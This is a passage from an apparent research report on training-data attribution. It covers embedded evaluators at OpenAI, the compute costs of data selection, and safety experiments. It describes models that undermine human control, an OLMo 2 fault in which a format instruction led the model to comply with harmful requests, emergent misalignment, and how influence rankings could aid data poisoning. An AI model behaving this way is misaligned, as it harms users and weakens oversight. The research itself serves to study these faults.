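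Cheng and colleagues also suggest giving this kind of access to auditors, who could use queries to find relevant data without reading the whole collection. A developer could then let auditors see the private passages in confidence. The public would have to trust the auditors' conclusions, so the terms they work under matter a great deal.

### Embedded assessors

OpenAI announced one version of such access on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* states that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its systems from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's promise to give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Attribution requires these materials, and outsiders usually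 lack them.

Apollo Research has perhaps the most suitable assignment for attribution. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of its tasks is to find out whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. Attribution could help by identifying the training examples that encourage such behaviour. OpenAI plans to give the team selected checkpoints and relevant training data, so the results would depend on whether the data provided include those examples.

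The other pilots have different limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though an OpenAI oversight committee will receive the full report. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

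Critics made the same complaint about the programme as a whole, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and cannot read the company's internal messages. She says only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees, who often know what outsiders have failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

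Redaction is a particular problem for attribution because the evidence consists largely of training data. An assessor might conclude that a few thousand documents taught a model to deceive, and the developer might then remove every example from the published report. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI offers some protection. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had a similar right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. Readers then know that evidence is missing, but they still can't check it.

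Embedded access can also bring a tool into a leading laboratory. Earlier in 2026, Goodfire's chief scientist thought such laboratories were unlikely to buy the company's training techniques. Goodfire's researchers will now use its platform inside OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes the purpose as safety, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the extra help with interpretability and relayed a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. A tool for finding flaws in training data could make OpenAI's models safer and more capable, while researchers elsewhere would still have to apply to use it.

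## How much attribution improves model training

Much of the case for withholding attribution tools depends on developers being able to use a ranking of training data to build stronger models. Experiments support this for narrow goals, since a small model trained on high-scoring data usually does better on the kind of task that guided the ranking. General ability improves less, and ordinary quality filters can produce most of that improvement. Some methods also need so much computing power that a developer would do better to use it for training on random data.

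### From scores to a training set

A developer can turn attribution into data selection in five steps:

1. Choose a target, such as practice questions from a science test, and compute the gradient of the model's loss on it.
2. Compute a gradient for every candidate training example.
3. Score each candidate by how much a training step on it should lower the loss on the target.
4. Keep the highest-scoring fraction and train on it.
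5. Train a second model on random data for the same total cost, including the cost of scoring, and compare the two.

Many selection methods shorten the influence formula by leaving out the inverse Hessian:

drop in target loss ≈ step size × (target gradient · candidate gradient).

Suppose the target gradient is (2, 1) and the step size is 0.01. A candidate with gradient (3, −1) has a dot product of 5 with the target, so training on it should lower the target loss by about 0.05. A candidate with gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −1 and should raise the loss by about 0.01. *ZOIF* (2026) uses the opposite sign, so its best candidates have the lowest scores.

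Developers can use attribution to select training data offline or online. In offline selection, they train a model once, score the data using the whole run, and train again from scratch on the highest-scoring examples. In online selection, they draw a batch of candidates at each step, score them with the current model, and train only on the highest-scoring ones. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a ready-made version of online selection in an open library.

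Attribution can help select training data even when it looks only a few steps ahead. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, scored candidate training examples by their predicted effect a set number of steps later. In four tests, the largest on a model with about a billion parameters, online selection that looked only a few steps ahead matched or beat offline selection. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effects, but the errors of the straight-line approximation build up at every step. Cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 made each step smaller and the approximation more accurate, and the best distance to look ahead rose from 5 steps to 25.

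Earlier attribution scores assumed a simpler training rule than AdamW, which most language models use. In tests on GPT-2, correcting this mismatch raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate. These experiments compared ways of using attribution with one another, so they don't show how much any of these approaches improves on random data.

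A training example can have a high influence score without containing what the developer is looking for. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled datasets to study grammar and factual knowledge. High-influence examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

### Fine-tuning

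LESS, which Mengzhou Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known method for choosing fine-tuning data. According to *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025), LESS starts with a few examples of one ability and picks training examples with similar gradients. It improved results more than random selection and methods that need less computation did. However, in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), Yin and Rush asked whether the improvement was worth the computation.

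The study fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each was trained on between 2.5 per cent and all of a pool of about 100 million tokens of instructions and answers. The study compared LESS with random selection, the BM25 keyword search, embedding similarity (which compares numerical summaries of what texts mean) and a method based on perplexity. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

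Computing the gradient for an example takes about as much compute as three forward passes through the model, which is roughly what training on the example takes. Suppose a developer wants to select 5,000 examples from a pool of 100,000, and training on one example takes one unit of compute. Scoring the pool takes 100,000 units and training on the selected examples takes 5,000, for a total of 105,000, while training on the whole pool would take 100,000. Selection is therefore worthwhile only if the selected 5 per cent produces a better model than the whole pool would. When modelling compute use, Yin and Rush assumed that it would not, and that every method reaches the same performance once it has used the whole pool.

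They reached a similar conclusion in their experiments, finding that methods based on gradients or perplexity were "almost never compute-optimal", and recommended simple ones such as keyword search. They estimated that gradient selection becomes worthwhile when the model being trained is about ten times the size of the model doing the scoring. In the example, with a scoring model a tenth of the size, scoring would take 10,000 units and the total would fall to 15,000.

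Yin and Rush also make an exception for developers who fine-tune the same model for many tasks. With ten tasks, the developer in the example could score the pool from one set of stored gradients, using about 100,000 + 10 × 5,000 = 150,000 units. Training on the whole pool ten times would take a million. Keyword search would take even fewer units, little more than 50,000, so selecting data with gradients would have to yield better data to justify the extra units.

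A large AI company is likely to meet both conditions, because it trains for many tasks and has small models that can score data for its large ones. The result is therefore less reassuring about leading developers than about a university group that wants to fine-tune one model once.

Attribution can also help by identifying bad examples to remove. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of the human preference data used to align language models is noisy. Filtering out noisy examples with influence functions produced stronger reward models, which score answers during preference training.

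### Pre-training

Pre-training offers more data to choose from, because public collections of web text contain trillions of tokens. In 2024, Logan Engstrom and colleagues applied datamodels to selecting this data with DsDm, which uses the examples in a training set to predict how well a model will perform. MATES, published the same year by Zichun Yu and colleagues, updates its choices during training. At intervals, it trains a copy of the model for one step on each of thousands of sample documents and records how the target loss changes. It then trains a small network to predict those changes and uses the predictions to choose the next batch of data.

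*BLISS* (2025) criticises MATES for judging documents by a single training step, which misses effects that build up over a whole run. Metagradient methods, which Engstrom and colleagues proposed in 2025, account for these effects by differentiating the finished model's performance with respect to the weight on each training example. They then raise the weights of examples that help, lower the weights of those that hurt, and train again. Each round takes more computation than an ordinary training run.

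Recent work has concentrated on online selection. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) chooses data partly at random, favouring candidates with high scores and marking down those that repeat what it has already chosen. The team, which included members of Alibaba's Qwen group, tested the method on GPT-2 XL, an old design with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model on 30 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Without the random element, average accuracy fell from 41.75 to 40.49 per cent, barely above the 40.29 per cent achieved by choosing data entirely at random.

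The gain of 1.46 points over random data depends heavily on one of the ten benchmarks, the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. The last column below gives the average for the other nine.

| Training data for GPT-2 XL | All ten benchmarks | WSC | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 30 billion tokens | 40.29% | 36.54% | 40.71% |
| GREATS, an earlier online method | 39.23% | 38.46% | 39.32% |
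| OPUS | 41.75% | 48.08% | 41.05% |
| OPUS with an ordinary target | 41.03% | 37.50% | 41.42% |
| Random, 60 billion tokens | 41.29% | 38.46% | 41.61% |

WSC accounts for about 1.15 points of the 1.46-point gain. Each of its questions has two answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and OPUS scored 48. The percentages are consistent with a test of 104 questions, on which OPUS answered 12 more questions correctly than random selection did. On the other nine benchmarks, OPUS gained about 0.3 points, while doubling the random data gained 0.9. The version with an ordinary target, which did not look for documents resembling the benchmarks, did better on these nine than the main version. GREATS did worse than random selection.

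OPUS did better on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier picked for educational value. It beat random selection by 3.2 points (1.5 without WSC) among documents with the lowest passing grade, but by only half a point among those with higher grades.

In its largest experiment, the team continued training Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on a collection of scientific text. Training on half a billion tokens chosen by OPUS gave better results on science tests than training on all three billion tokens in the collection. OPUS probably still saves computation when scoring is included. It scored two candidates for each one it kept, so even if scoring took as much computation as training, the total would equal training on 1.5 billion tokens, half the computation needed to train on the whole collection.

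### Counting the cost

Wang and colleagues call their comparisons compute-matched because each model trains on the same number of tokens. This excludes the computation spent on scoring, which they measured separately as an extra 4.7 per cent. They kept this overhead low partly by scoring only the first 512 tokens of each candidate, although the sequences for GPT-2 XL were 6,144 tokens long.

Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, ran OPUS on a smaller model with shorter sequences, and each training step took four to seven times as long as an ordinary one. They also cite a 2023 study by Jean Kaddour and colleagues in which the gains from online selection largely disappeared once the computation used for scoring was counted.

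DAiSy is Fan and Jaggi's attempt to avoid that extra computation. Ordinary training already computes gradients for the documents it uses, so scoring their usefulness takes little extra work. DAiSy uses these scores to fit a linear formula that predicts a document's usefulness from its embedding. It then ranks new candidate documents with the formula, without running them through the language model. By their count, this adds about 5.6 per cent to the computation.

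The experiments used models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, trained on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb. The target was a set of practice questions from five benchmarks, mostly about science and common sense. DAiSy and embedding similarity each kept one document in four, and MATES kept one in five. The results below are for the smaller model, and lower losses are better.

| Method | GPU-hours | Loss on target tasks | Loss on general web text |
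|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.8 | 3.521 | 2.887 |
| Embedding similarity | 32.8 | 3.321 | 3.000 |
| DAiSy | 33.7 | 3.299 | 3.001 |
| MATES | 66.5 to 76.8 | 3.435 | 2.887 |

MATES ended with a lower target loss than random selection but used more than twice as much computing time. More than half of MATES's time went on training its scoring network and scoring documents. When the random run finished, after 28.8 GPU-hours, both methods still had a higher loss than random selection, with MATES at 3.573 and OPUS at 3.625. OPUS would have needed about 209 GPU-hours to complete the run. A developer with a fixed computing budget would have done better with random data than with either method.

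DAiSy reached the final loss of the random run after training on 7.6 times fewer tokens. The saving can be worked out as follows:

1. The random run took 28.8 GPU-hours.
2. A full DAiSy run took 33.7, so the first 1/7.6 of it took about 4.4.
3. In that time DAiSy trained on about 4.4 billion tokens, chosen from about 17.7 billion.
4. Fan and Jaggi's totals cover only the training steps, so the cost of embedding those 17.7 billion tokens has to be added. The embedding network is about as large as the main body of the language model. If embedding a token takes a third of the work of training on it, this adds about 5 GPU-hours.
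5. The total is about 9.5 GPU-hours, a saving of about two-thirds.

The saving depends on how selective the developer is. At DAiSy's most selective setting, which keeps one document in 64, embedding all the candidates for a full run would take about 600 GPU-hours by the same estimate, more than 20 times as many as the random run. But a developer can reuse the embeddings for every later model, and computing them takes no longer when the language model is larger. For a very large model, embedding could be a small part of the total compute.

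Attribution also accounts for only part of the saving. Embedding similarity, which uses no gradients, achieved 90 per cent of DAiSy's improvement in target loss at this setting. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 45.11 per cent for similarity and 45.15 for DAiSy. Gradients helped more when the selection was stricter. With one document in 64 selected, similarity reached 46.38 per cent and DAiSy 48.52, compared with 43.22 for random data.

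Fan and Jaggi trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance. They also ran the competing methods themselves, and the developers of MATES or OPUS might have got better results.

### Narrow and general gains

In Fan and Jaggi's experiments, models that improved on the target tasks got worse at predicting ordinary web text. At the strictest setting, the 720-million-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions in the target, rose from 55 to 71 per cent. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and was not part of the target, accuracy fell from 43 to 38 per cent. But some of the improvement carried over to tests outside the target, such as OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, where accuracy rose from 20 to 26 per cent.

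A broad target helped much less. When Fan and Jaggi's target was a sample of web text spread evenly over 16 topics, DAiSy did no better than random selection on the benchmarks. Random selection already provides a broad mixture, so selecting documents typical of the web adds little.

High-quality educational text was a better general target, but a much simpler method can also find similar text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier grades each document once, without using the model being trained.

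| Training data for the 720-million-parameter model | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Random web text | 49.01% |
| Random documents from FineWeb-Edu | 52.15% |
| DAiSy with an educational target, one document in 64 | 53.05% |

The classifier alone produced about 3.1 of the 4 points, and attribution added 0.9. After instruction tuning, DAiSy still led FineWeb-Edu by 0.8 points on questions in chat format, but FineWeb-Edu was slightly ahead with plain prompts.

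In six languages other than English, attribution added even less. DAiSy with a high-quality target scored 26.5 per cent on one knowledge test and 29.9 on another, compared with 27.3 and 29.8 for training directly on documents that a quality classifier had approved. The models were small and the first test has four options per question, so neither approach did much better than guessing on that test. When the target was benchmark questions, about 80 per cent of the text DAiSy chose was Chinese, even though the target contained all six languages equally, and the trained model's loss on web text in the other five languages rose.

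OPUS provides the best evidence for a general gain. It lowered GPT-2 XL's average perplexity from 3.37 to 3.26, with improvements in all ten subject areas that Wang and colleagues tested, from health to computing. Average accuracy on six benchmarks that were not used to select the data rose from 38.1 to 40.1 per cent. A simpler method, choosing the documents that the model predicted worst, lowered average perplexity almost as much, to 3.28, but improved the benchmark scores less.

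Selection also helps less when data are scarce. Fan and Jaggi restricted the smaller model to a pool of 10 billion tokens, so training on randomly selected data went through the pool more than three times. DAiSy then lowered target loss by about 0.20, compared with 0.36 before, even after they tuned the method for the smaller pool. Versions that gave too much weight to past scores repeatedly selected the same documents and began to overfit. Selection by embedding similarity did the same and never recovered.

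This matters for the largest developers, which may already be using much of the good public text. A team that needs most of its data cannot discard 63 documents out of 64. It could still use attribution to decide which documents to repeat or how to order them, but these experiments provide little evidence of how much that would help.

### Use by leading developers

Alibaba's part in OPUS shows that people at a leading developer are interested in influence-based selection, but not that Alibaba used the method to build a released Qwen model. Google's TrackStar team likewise published a study of tracing rather than a method for training models.

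Other developers could be using influence-based selection without outsiders knowing. A company's data selection methods are valuable trade secrets, and Cheng and colleagues expected most laboratories to use attribution privately. A company that says nothing about influence-based selection may never have tried it, may have abandoned it, or may use it every day.

A company's silence about a method is stronger evidence that it doesn't use the method if it would be likely to disclose using it. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a company uses the method, and that a company using it would say so only one time in ten. Silence then lowers the estimate only from 50 per cent to 47. If the company normally publishes its whole training process and would mention the method 95 times out of 100, silence lowers the estimate to about 5 per cent. Fully open models such as Ai2's Olmo are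 therefore a better place to look for evidence than closed ones.

Published results also don't show how well these methods would work on the largest models. In Fan and Jaggi's tests, the reduction in tokens fell from a factor of 7.6 for the smaller model to 4.7 for the larger. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model had seen less data relative to its size. But scoring takes less compute relative to training when a small model can do it for a large one. Even a saving of a few per cent would be worth millions of dollars to a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run.

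### A larger supply of data

Attribution might also improve models by making people more willing to share private data. OpenMined's *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) argues that owners hold back because they must allow either every use of their data or none. A hospital, for example, might want to let a model use its records to answer doctors' questions but not insurers'. The non-profit believes that if owners could enforce such choices, most would let their data be used for at least some predictions, and AI could draw on a million times more data.

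That figure is very uncertain. OpenMined itself estimates that people write about 3,500 times as much text in a year as the largest training sets contain, so most of the million-fold increase would have to come from other kinds of data. Much of the text is private email and messages, which many people would refuse to share on any terms.

The proposal also has little to do with the methods whose release is in dispute. OpenMined regards influence functions as an unsolved problem, because ordinary training mixes the contributions of different sources in the same parameters. It instead proposes models that keep general skills such as grammar in a shared network and each owner's facts in a separate store that the owner can switch off. It admits that nobody has yet shown that knowledge can be divided this way. Owners could withdraw their data at any time, so a developer would have less control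 over such a model than over an ordinary one.

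## How much attribution helps safety

People who build attribution tools expect them to help with safety in four ways:

1. Finding the source of bad behaviour, so that a developer can repair the data behind it.
2. Filtering hazardous data, such as text that would help someone make a weapon.
3. Auditing contamination, which means checking whether a model does well on a test because it saw the questions in training.
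4. Studying generalisation, meaning how models apply their training data to new situations, as Anthropic did in 2023.

The best evidence about attribution's safety benefits comes from retraining. Researchers delete the training examples that an attribution method ranks highest, train the model again, and check whether the bad behaviour falls more than it does when they delete the same number at random.

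Developers can also look for unsafe training data without attribution, by classifying the text itself. WildGuard is a classifier that labels requests and answers as safe or harmful, and developers can ask a language model to do the same. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) argues that such classifiers assess what a text means but ignore how strongly it affects the model. That is a good reason to prefer attribution if it estimates those effects well.

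Many tests use planted data, because nobody knows the true causes of a behaviour in a real corpus. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixes in harmful examples and measures how many of them each method ranks near the top. But finding bad examples is different from predicting their effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues used WildGuard and EK-FAC to sort a mixture of good and bad advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, WildGuard scored 0.9998 and EK-FAC 0.9171. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the retrained model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

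The retraining studies have focused on bad behaviour rather than contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. Text-match tools such as OLMoTrace already find questions copied word for word, so attribution would be most useful for finding paraphrased or translated ones.

### A fault in OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigates a fault that nobody planted. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 7B to imitate example answers and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added an instruction about format. For example, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor both before and after DPO. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the model still always refused before DPO, but after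 DPO it complied in 95 per cent of attempts. The problem was worse in the 32-billion-parameter model.

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri searched about 378,000 preference pairs for the cause by comparing activations inside the model:

1. They collected 150 prompts on which the earlier version refused and the later one complied. They ran both answers through the earlier version and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer.
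2. They averaged the 150 results into a single list of numbers, the probe.
3. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
4. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe. This is the dot product of the two lists divided by both of their lengths, and it runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

Suppose the probe is (3, 4) and a pair's difference is (4, 3). The dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. If the pair's labels were swapped, its difference would be (−4, −3) and its similarity −0.96. The method can therefore distinguish two pairs that have the same text but swapped labels.

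In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer was a refusal, sometimes of a fairly mild request. GPT-4o had chosen the accepted answers by grading responses against a rubric, and Xiao and Aranguri suspect that it systematically mislabelled some pairs.

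They then changed the data, repeated the DPO stage and tested the result on 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses | Effect on a maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable change |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Small drop |
| Delete all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change |

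Deleting or swapping pairs also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The 84 per cent reduction probably required deleting much more data than the 8 per cent deleted in the first row. Twenty language models wrote the answers, and if all of them contributed equally, about 37 per cent of pairs would include an answer from at least one of any four models. Different ranking methods also identified different sets of four, so the experiment does not establish that these four models were uniquely responsible.

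When each method was used to delete 30,000 pairs, the probe reduced harmful responses more than either GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge of toxicity, or a version of LESS adapted to preference pairs. LESS is a gradient-based method for choosing fine-tuning data. With the smallest deletion, however, both other methods did better than the probe. Goodfire did not test EK-FAC, so the result does not show that a probe would beat the best influence functions.

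Ranking the whole data set cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, which was probably much larger. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 and generated 100 answers to each from both versions of the model, both with and without the formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers. The judge scored about 756,000 answers for $500, so at the same price per answer the search for prompts would have cost over $2,000. The gradient method also depended on these prompts, but the judge did not. For a single investigation, the judge may therefore have been the cheapest method. A developer who could find suitable prompts with less searching would avoid most of the extra cost.

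All three methods need someone to notice the fault first. Xiao and Aranguri also tried grouping test prompts with the training pairs that pushed the model in similar directions. In one group, compliance with harmful requests increased during DPO, though they do not claim that this alone would have led them to the formatting trick.

### Attribution to a concept

Developers usually want to trace a trait such as malice or flattery, but an ordinary influence function traces a particular answer. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The influence function linked this answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cookery.

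Concept Influence keeps the rest of the formula and changes the query. A direction v inside the model represents the concept, and a(x) is the list of activations at one layer when the model processes a text x. The dot product v · a(x) measures how active the concept is, and its gradient replaces the gradient of the answer's loss:

concept influence of z = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

For the revenge answer, the new query led to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

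This calculation takes as long as an ordinary influence function. The twentyfold speed-up that Kowal and colleagues report comes from a simpler method, Vector Filter, which drops the gradients and the Hessian and scores a training answer by how active the concept is in it. Projection Difference, an earlier method, also subtracts the concept's activity in the answer the model would have given by itself. If the concept's activity is 3 in the training answer and 2.8 in the model's own answer, Vector Filter gives the example a high score of 3, but Projection Difference gives it only 0.2, because training on it would teach the model little new.

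| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the two gradient methods do not include the work of approximating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets. Half of each set was sound, and the other half contained one kind of bad example: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure computer code or wrong answers to maths problems. A language model then rated how "evil" the trained model's answers were. Concept Influence best identified which examples to delete in all four sets. Vector Filter and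 Projection Difference did well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the behaviour they cause. On the maths problems, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, perhaps because wrong answers do not resemble evil behaviour. The ranking changed for other traits and models. For flattery, Projection Difference did best on two of the four sets.

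Kowal and colleagues also tested how filtering ordinary data affects usefulness. They fine-tuned an earlier Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which two or three per cent is toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5 per cent that Vector Filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8, avoiding about five-sixths of the increase.

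In this test the safety filter also cut the training data by 95 per cent, which would interest even a developer who did not care about safety. Some of that reduction may have little to do with the filter, since a random 5 per cent of the conversations might also be enough to teach a model to follow instructions. Ordinary influence functions did slightly better than Concept Influence when very little data remained and slightly worse when more did, but neither matched the method that needed no gradients.

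### Training on the worst examples

The same rankings can be used to make a model worse. Kowal and colleagues found that models trained on only the 10 to 20 per cent of examples ranked most influential became more evil than models trained on the full set. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 per cent after training on the full set and about 10 per cent after training on the selected examples.

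Part of this increase occurred because half of each full data set was harmless. Any method that picks out mostly bad examples therefore produces a more harmful training set, even if it chooses among the bad examples at random. To find out whether some bad examples do more damage than others, researchers have to start with data that are all bad.

Paulo and colleagues did this with 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and with similar sets about cars and education. Their study follows *Mitigating emergent misalignment with data attribution* (2025), by Louis Jaburi and colleagues. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists that paper as a withdrawn conference submission. According to Quirke and colleagues, the 2025 project's filtering reduced emergent misalignment as much as filtering with WildGuard, and in some cases more.

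Both projects had to turn a judge's opinion into a query. Influence functions need a quantity with a gradient, and a score from a judge has none. They solved this with a policy-gradient loss, a technique from reinforcement learning. The 2026 version works as follows:

1. The misaligned model answers each test question ten times.
2. A judge scores every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned).
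3. Subtract the question's average score from each answer's score.
4. Compute the gradient for each answer, multiply it by the adjusted score, and add up the results.

If three answers score 1, 2 and 9, subtracting the average of 4 gives adjusted scores of −3, −2 and 5. These sum to zero, so anything that all three gradients share, such as the direction that makes the model write in English, cancels out, leaving the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. A developer can use this to trace any behaviour that a judge can recognise, without writing an example of the exact words to look for.

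Fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on all the career advice made about 45 per cent of its answers to 44 test questions misaligned. The team then used several methods to choose a fifth of the advice to delete, and retrained the model 12 times for each method, with different random starting points and orders of the data.

| Fifth of the career advice deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
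| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Attribution had found differences that WildGuard missed, and training on small selections of the data widened them. When the team trained on 5 per cent of the data (295 examples), the misalignment rate ranged from 20 to 60 per cent, depending on which examples they chose. A random 5 per cent did about as much harm as the full set.

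These contrasts overstate the practical gain for a developer cleaning a data set. Removing the worst fifth of a collection of dangerous advice still left 40 per cent of answers misaligned, and a developer who knew the advice was dangerous would remove all of it. When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with good, as a real data set might, WildGuard was about as useful as attribution. The results are more valuable for studying generalisation, but the team has no convincing answer to the main question of what makes an example potent. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but neither trait predicted the effects of retraining as well as the influence scores did.

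The scores are also largely specific to the model that produced them. When the team retrained OLMo using scores from Qwen or Llama models, filtering usually had a smaller effect. On the car advice set, the rank correlation between different models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the other two sets it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A published list of the most dangerous examples would therefore be unreliable for anyone using a different model, who would do better to run the attribution again.

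An attacker who can fine-tune a model and already has thousands of bad examples gains little from knowing which are worst, since a few hundred chosen at random would be enough. The ranking would be more useful to someone trying to slip a small number of harmful examples into another developer's training data. Neither study tested such an attack.

### Behaviours that filtering does not remove

Emergent misalignment is a favourable case for filtering because researchers know that the fine-tuning data caused it. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee looked at seven ordinary habits of a chat model, including using bold text, arguing both sides of a question, giving politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B that had not yet had instruction training on a sample of 25,000 of Ai2's training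 examples, then ranked the examples for each habit with EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations and a language-model judge.

Deleting the top 10 per cent and retraining was generally no better than deleting 10 per cent at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the retrained model used it as often as before. Removing bold-text asterisks from the training examples did not reduce the share of answers with bold text, although a reader who attempted a quick replication reported that cleaning the right part of the data helped.

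Filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests, and Rosser and Lee confirmed the cause with the reverse experiment. Fine-tuning a model only on programming problems did not make it more likely to refuse, but the refusals returned when they added back the documents that the judge and the probe had ranked highest for refusal.

Fine-tuning on programming problems alone produced most of the other habits to some extent. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to play a typical AI assistant, because an earlier stage of its training included similar data. Almost any conversation-style fine-tuning could then bring out the whole character, including its liberal leanings. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version of the model without that earlier stage, which fits the explanation. Their fine-tuning run was small, so filtering might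 do more in a full one. But if they are right, even a perfect attribution tool could miss the cause if it were only used on the fine-tuning data, because the habits came from the earlier stage.

To check their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then had each method choose 6,000 to delete.

| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
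|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC deleted more bad examples than comparing activations did but left twice as much misalignment, so it seems to have missed the more influential ones. Paulo and colleagues found the reverse, but they posed their queries differently, contrasting aligned answers with misaligned ones. That difference may matter as much as the choice of method. The judge's task was easy because reckless financial advice looks quite unlike ordinary conversation. It would have been much harder if every example had been bad advice.

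In *IF-Guide* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues also found that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding the training records that make a model toxic. They therefore scored individual tokens and suppressed the harmful ones during training. A model with 7.5 times fewer parameters than the one being trained could compute the scores.

### Simpler methods and open data

The safety case for releasing scalable influence functions is weaker if simpler methods work as well. In Goodfire's study, a probe reduced the fault more than a gradient method did, and on the OpenAssistant conversations the best method took a twentieth of the time. A judge and a probe did much better than EK-FAC on the reckless financial advice. Influence functions have done best where reading the data is little help, either because every example is bad or because the bad examples look nothing like the behaviour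 they cause. These cases matter for safety because an ordinary filter would miss them.

Even these successes used only a few thousand fine-tuning examples, which existing libraries can handle, so they did not depend on the engineering that lets influence functions search a whole pre-training corpus. Someone who wants to publish a faster method for trillions of tokens therefore needs a separate safety argument, perhaps about removing hazardous knowledge during pre-training. The biosecurity experiment by Quirke and colleagues gives some support to this argument, but it dealt with fine-tuning.

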